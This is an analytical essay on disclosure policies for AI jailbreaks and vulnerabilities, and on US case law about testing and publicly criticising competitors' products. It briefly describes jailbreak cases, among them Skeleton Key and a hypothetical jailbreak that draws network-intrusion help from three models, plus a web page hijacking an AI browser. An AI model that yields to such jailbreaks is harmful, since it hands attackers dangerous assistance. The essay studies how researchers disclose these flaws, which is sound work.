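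The weak point in Transluce's policy is its third condition, which requires that a fix exist. Russinovich, whose Skeleton Key jailbreak worked on seven models, thinks developers can't fix susceptibility to jailbreaks in today's models. If he is right, a universal jailbreak fails this condition, even though Transluce lists it as an example. Transluce presumably counts blocking the known wording as a fix, and could make the policy clearer by stating this.

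The policy also has five exceptions. Transluce may:

- withhold details that would mostly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch;
- keep some attack prompts secret so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the published examples;
- skip the warning if a developer has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor;
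- follow a binding agreement with a developer, even where it conflicts with the policy;
- remove personal information.

The third exception gives developers a reason to treat researchers well, but it could apply to many companies. Based on the percentages in the Edinburgh study, only about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had a safe harbor clause in 2025. Skipping a warning also puts the developer's customers at risk, though they had no say in how it treats researchers. Transluce kept the exception optional, so it can still warn a hostile company when many users are at risk.

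The exception for binding agreements matters most for testers like Irregular. A developer that gives Transluce special access could require it to keep its findings confidential, and that contract would override Transluce's promise to publish in 60 days. Transluce says only that it would try to follow the spirit of its policy.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote the policy partly to comply with AEF-1, a standard for outside testers of AI systems. Requirement 5.4 of the standard obliges testers to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organizations whose launch event Transluce hosted. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the standard to Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues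 and dates version 1 to December 4, 2025.

Most of AEF-1 is about keeping a tester independent of the developer that gives it access. SecureBio, a forum member that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, helped write the standard and explains how it complies. It discloses who funded each assessment, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and controls its own methods and conclusions. Developers can read a report before publication and mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavorable. OpenAI and Anthropic published no comparable terms for their 2025 exchange.

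Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The checklist covers only testers employed by the developer or a direct competitor during the test, so it misses a tester who left the company last month or is about to join it. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Medical journals commonly ask about conflicts from the past few years.

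AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the tester. It does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, and only requires the tester to disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an outside assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested the year before. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But if Goodfire published a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, readers would have the same question about its motives as they had about Brave's when it reported on Comet. Disclosing the stake would let readers raise that question, but a rule against control by competitors would reassure them more.

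### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, a finder discovers a jailbreak that gets three companies' models to give useful help with breaking into computer networks. Two of the models are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The third belongs to an invented company that releases its weights openly and has no disclosure policy. If the finder reports the jailbreak the same day, the policies lead to these results:

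| Policy the finder follows | Does it cover the jailbreak? | Who gets a warning | When the finder publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Probably not | If it applied, each developer | No date, and usually only with consent |
| Anthropic's | Not clearly, and closed models only with authorization | If it applied, all three developers | February 3 |
| CERT/CC's | Yes, if CERT/CC accepts the case | Every affected developer it can reach | February 18 |
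| Transluce's | Yes, at least for the two closed models | OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps the third company | Normally by March 5 |

An independent researcher with no disclosure policy of their own would have to follow the developers' instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic would each direct the report to a safety channel, and Anthropic would also ask the researcher to write to the other two companies. The third company has no channel for receiving it. A shared reporting center like the one Longpre and Appel propose would at least save the researcher from searching for an address.

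The three publication dates differ by a month at most, but the need for consent could make a bigger difference. Under OpenAI's rules, if one of the developers kept asking for more time, the finder might have to wait months or decide that the developer had not been diligent. Under the other three policies, a slow developer would delay publication only if the finder granted an extension.

The third company is the hardest case. Transluce could leave it out because the company offers no safe harbor. By a strict reading of Transluce's definition, the jailbreak may not be a security vulnerability in this company's model, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. The same prompt would then be a security vulnerability in two products and a behavioral flaw in the third. Transluce could resolve this by publishing a description and withholding the prompt, which its exception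 for dangerous information allows. This would protect the third company's users better than a waiting period of any length.

If the jailbreak only got the models to write insults, Transluce would probably treat it as a behavioral flaw in all three and could publish it on January 5 without warning anyone.

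## The law on testing and naming a competitor's product

A company that follows a disclosure policy can still face a lawsuit. US law treats testing a competitor's product separately from what the tester publishes about it. Contracts, copyright law and the federal anti-hacking law limit the testing. False-advertising law limits what a company may say afterward if the statement helps it sell something. The two most useful court cases involve ordinary security software, so applying them to AI models takes some guesswork.

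### What the AI companies' terms prohibit

A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses prohibits customers from trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Education Terms* contained nearly the same words in July 2026. On an ordinary reading, this wording covers jailbreaks. A tester could argue that it covers only filters and other barriers around the model, not the model's training to refuse, but relying on that argument is risky.

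OpenAI also prohibits customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, except for certain uses that its services agreement permits. Its *Business Terms* add a ban on "model extraction or stealing attacks".

Anthropic's main restriction concerns the customer's purpose. Its *K12 Terms*, written for schools, prohibit using its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' legal documents, recorded the same clause in Anthropic's commercial terms in May 2026. A company that only tests Claude and publishes the results has not built a competing product, but Anthropic has a better case if the company also gives the results to engineers working on its own model. Anthropic relied on its ban on building competing products when it cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025.

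The 2025 version of Anthropic's separate usage policy also prohibited jailbreaking without the company's prior authorization. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic reorganized that policy effective November 12, 2026, so a tester would need to check the new wording.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, barred users from circumventing safety filters but allowed exceptions for educational or scientific reasons. Google Cloud's terms at that time let customers publish benchmark results if they gave enough detail for others to repeat the test and if they let Google test their products in return. Other very large cloud companies needed Google's consent, a requirement that would have affected Microsoft more than Brave.

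The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses above do not prohibit publishing a benchmark. Security companies' terms are often stricter. As of July 2026, CrowdStrike's terms prohibited customers from conducting "competitive benchmarking" or publishing any performance data about its products, although customers could compare products for their own use. CrowdStrike published performance data about DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and did not need DeepSeek's permission, because it ran a downloaded copy under a license that allows almost any use.

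The most likely penalty for breaching a hosted model's terms of use is a closed account. To win damages, the developer would have to show that the breach caused it a loss, and customers who leave after reading an accurate report do so because of the flaw rather than the breach.

### CrowdStrike tries to stop a public test

CrowdStrike went to court over a contract of this kind in 2017. It had hired NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, to evaluate its Falcon software privately in April 2016. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the quality of the work. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, one of CrowdStrike's concerns was that the tests had marked legitimate programs, such as Skype, as malicious. While the companies were discussing a third round of testing, NSS Labs told CrowdStrike that it also planned a public test.

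NSS Labs got its copy of Falcon for the public test through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited customers from giving outsiders access to the software and prohibited competitive analysis. On February 10, four days before NSS Labs was to present its results at a large security conference, CrowdStrike sued and asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication.

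The court refused on February 13. In the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the judge considered three legal claims:

- **Breach of contract.** The private agreement stopped NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test. The judge was not convinced that it had done so. NSS Labs might have broken a promise to return or destroy the software, but money could make up for that.
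- **Interference with Constellation's contract.** CrowdStrike had to show that NSS Labs knew about the contract and intentionally helped to cause the breach. NSS Labs said it had never had to click through CrowdStrike's terms, and the judge found no evidence that it knew of them.
- **Theft of trade secrets.** NSS Labs had tested Falcon from the outside, by attacking it and recording what it caught. The report did not reveal how Falcon detected threats.

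The judge also reasoned that CrowdStrike could respond publicly to an inaccurate report, and that buyers would benefit from the exchange. He or she cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 as evidence of the public's interest in such tests. This federal law voids standard-form contract terms that prohibit reviews and performance assessments. The judge did not rule that it voided CrowdStrike's terms. The law protects reviews by individuals, so a company such as Cisco might not be able to rely on it.

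Most jailbreak testers would find it hard to argue, as NSS Labs did, that they never saw the terms, because a company accepts OpenAI's terms when it opens its own account. The trade-secret reasoning helps testers more, because a jailbreak report usually describes a model's outputs and not how the model works.

NSS Labs published its results on February 14 and gave Falcon a "caution" rating. NSS Labs later sued CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry standards group, accusing them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. It settled with CrowdStrike in May 2019 on confidential terms. According to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*, NSS Labs admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it had not turned on Falcon's attack-prevention features. It apologized for publishing "inaccurate test results".

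A federal judge in California dismissed the conspiracy claims that August, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. NSS Labs (2019) announced in December that it had dropped the suit.

The apology is awkward for anyone who cites the Delaware decision as a victory for independent testing, because the judge had described the report as "likely true". The settlement is secret, so it is hard to know how far the apology reflected the evidence and how far it was a condition of ending the lawsuit. But a company risks the same dispute if it publishes a test and doesn't say whether the product's protections were on, an omission Microsoft made with Skeleton Key.

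### Copyright law and the anti-hacking law

US copyright law prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even without copying anything. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024, the office advised against an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior, and the Librarian followed its advice.

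The office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from the law on digital locks would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The office did not conclude that such research was unimportant, and it suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

An older exemption for good-faith security research remains in force. It covers software on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer if its owner or operator agrees, so it helps little with a hosted chatbot whose developer objects. However, a customer who types a jailbreak into a chat window has probably not broken a digital lock, because the developer has already given that customer access. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

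The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. This suggests that a paying customer who jailbreaks a model may have breached a contract but has not broken the hacking law. Wiz would have faced more legal risk when it opened DeepSeek's unsecured database, because DeepSeek had never offered it an account there.

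In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer charge researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not prevent a company from suing. It is unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

### What a safe harbor promises

Because the law leaves these gaps, researchers have asked developers for safe harbors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing and that developers' policies often discouraged such testing.

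In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor promise for AI research. It is separate from the company's older safe harbor for conventional security research because getting a model to produce unintended output may not count as finding a security flaw. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that each organization using its service chooses whether to adopt the AI version. The older promise is on by default for new programs.

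An organization that adopts either version declares that good-faith research is authorized. This has legal value because a company that has authorized the testing would have difficulty calling it unauthorized access. HackerOne also advises organizations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw the protection afterward.

The promise binds only the organization that makes it. If a finder tries one jailbreak on three companies' models and only one company has adopted the safe harbor, the other two can still sue. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't expand the list of products a program covers.

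HackerOne's explanation does not exclude competitors, but its definition of good faith may exclude some of them. The tester must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, and use the results "primarily" to promote security or safety. Brave wrote that it had examined Comet to compare it with Brave's own assistant. Brave could argue that this comparison was a search for flaws and that it mainly used the results to warn the public. A developer that copied a rival's answers to train its own model could not make that argument. HackerOne leaves each organization responsible for its own program rules, so a developer could also try to exclude competitors explicitly.

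A promise not to sue over research would probably not protect a company that published something false about a rival in order to win customers.

### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

Enigma Software and Malwarebytes both sell programs that find and remove malware. For eight years, Malwarebytes' software did not flag or block Enigma's. Under new criteria that Malwarebytes adopted on October 5, 2016, it began to label two of Enigma's products "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs" and to block them. Enigma sued two days later in New York, and the court transferred the case to California.

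Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating because Enigma had sued a software review site affiliated with Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said that Enigma's programs were "scareware", which alarms people about harmless files. In December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software. Malwarebytes then began blocking Enigma's website as "malicious".

A trial judge first dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that protects companies when they filter objectionable material. The appeals court revived it in 2019, ruling that the protection does not cover blocking driven by hostility to a competitor. The trial judge then dismissed it again, finding that Malwarebytes' labels were opinions.

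Enigma's main claim was under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. Enigma had to allege a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement, a tendency to deceive a substantial part of the audience, a likely effect on what people buy, use in interstate commerce, and injury to itself. The second appeal dealt mainly with whether the labels were statements of fact.

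In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that "malicious" and "threat" could be statements of fact. The court's test is whether a claim is specific and measurable enough to be proven false. Malwarebytes, a security company, had applied the words to a particular program during a malware scan, so a reasonable customer could conclude that the program was malware, even though the words are vague on their own. Malware is software written to damage a computer or get into it without permission, and the majority thought an expert could determine whether a program fits that description.

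The majority agreed with the trial judge that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague. It also distinguished the labels from general praise. If Malwarebytes had said only that its product was better than Enigma's, Enigma would have had no claim.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that "threat" and "malicious" describe a range of features with no clear line at which the words begin to apply. Enigma had cited a NIST glossary to show that "threat" has an accepted meaning, but he pointed out that it gave at least 20 definitions of the word. According to Malwarebytes' user guide, some files it listed as threats were not malicious. He warned that security companies would now have to fear a lawsuit whenever a court might disagree with a classification.

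Bumatay's argument is more persuasive about "threat" than about "malicious". A security company that calls a website malicious tells customers that the site will harm them, and customers pay for that judgment because they expect it to be more than a matter of taste. Tushnet (2023) observes in *The fact/opinion divide* that courts generally seem more willing to treat a company's criticism of a rival as a factual claim than to treat its praise of itself as one.

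At this stage, the court had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, so its ruling did not decide whether the labels were false. In June 2024, the Northern District of California refused Malwarebytes' next request to dismiss the case in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), again without deciding whether Enigma's products were malicious.

In the 2024 order, the judge thought a label inside a product could be an advertisement, since Enigma alleged that people saw the warnings during a free trial, near a button marked "Upgrade Now". Enigma also alleged that hundreds of its users had complained and that some had canceled orders.

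Goldman criticized this reasoning in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*. If a warning is an advertisement during a free trial, the same warning has a different legal status once the customer has paid. He predicted that most security companies would stop labeling one another's products as threats, even when the label was correct.

### A blog post that calls a rival's model unsafe

Suppose a company that sells AI models publishes a post about a competitor's model. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a court would probably treat these invented statements as follows:

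| Statement | Fact or opinion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is better than theirs." | Opinion | The court gave almost the same example |
| "Their model is potentially risky." | Opinion | It is as vague as "potentially unwanted" |
| "Their model is unsafe." | Could be either | It depends on what readers take the word to mean |
| "Their model complied with all 50 harmful requests in our test." | Fact | The test records can prove it true or false |
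| "A web page can make their browser give away your login code." | Fact | An expert can try it |

"Unsafe" is a harder case than "malicious" because the term has no accepted definition for AI models. It could mean that a determined user can get bomb-making instructions, that the model flatters people who have delusions, or that strangers can hijack an agent built on it. A court could reasonably call the word an opinion if it stood alone, but if it appeared above a chart of successful attacks in a security company's report, readers might think the model had failed a recognized test.

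The Ninth Circuit considered product ratings in an earlier case about nutritional supplements, *Ariix v. NutriSearch*. The publisher of a guide gave products up to five stars, based on 18 criteria. The court held that the stars were opinion, because choosing the criteria was a matter of judgment. The guide also gave a medal to manufacturers that met two measurable conditions, and the court held that denying the medal to a company that met them could be a false statement of fact. By this reasoning, a court could treat an overall safety score that combines several benchmarks as opinion, but treat a claim that a model failed a named benchmark as a statement of fact that can be proved false.

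A finder who gives exact figures is more likely to be making a factual claim, but also has better evidence if the developer sues. Cisco could defend its statement that R1 blocked none of 50 requests by producing the 50 answers.

A company that publishes accurate figures can still be liable under the Lanham Act, which also covers statements that are literally true but likely to mislead. A post could mislead by naming one company for a weakness that all its competitors share. CrowdStrike's "up to 50%" figure for R1's code could also mislead, but to win a claim over it, DeepSeek would have to show that the statement was commercial advertising, that it misled a substantial part of the audience, and that it affected sales.

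Many of the published findings could qualify as advertising. The factors in the 2024 order are whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The order cites an earlier New York ruling that treated blog posts as advertisements when they promoted the publisher's products as superior to Enigma's and linked to a place to buy them. SquareX's page on Comet comes fairly close to this, with a sales pitch above the findings. Goldman's criticism of the 2024 order would not help SquareX much, because he objected that Malwarebytes' labels were part of a product rather than promotional posts.

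A finder that sells something other than a rival model can still face a Lanham Act claim because, according to the order, the Act has not required the two companies to be direct competitors since a 2014 Supreme Court decision. A finder that published its technical report without a sales pitch would be legally safer, and readers would have one less reason to distrust the report.

The same rules apply to a developer's reply. Perplexity called SquareX's work "fake security research", and Bumatay's dissent cites an earlier case in which the court found the word "fake" too subjective to support a claim. A court could check Perplexity's more specific statement that SquareX was wrong about whether users had to consent. It could also check Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts, since the Lanham Act covers false statements in advertising about another company's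 "commercial activities" as well as its products.

### Open questions about AI models

The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, and in eight other western states. Judges elsewhere may follow it or agree with Bumatay. The Delaware decision carries less weight because it came from a single trial judge who had three days to decide and an incomplete record. These rules are all American, so a European developer such as Mistral could look for a more favorable law at home.

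None of these decisions involved an AI model. They leave open whether a jailbreak breaches a ban on bypassing "safety mitigations", and whether a developer could use such a ban to suppress an accurate report. The Delaware judge's view of the public interest suggests that a court would hesitate to stop publication, but it might be more willing to block a post containing a working jailbreak for dangerous material.

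A model developer may also find it harder than Enigma did to prove that a statement was false. An expert can examine an old copy of Enigma's software years later. The developer of a hosted model may have replaced it several times before a trial, and even on the day of the test the model may have given different answers to the same prompt. The developer would have to prove the report wrong, probably with its own archived copy of the model, and the finder would need its saved prompts and answers to respond.
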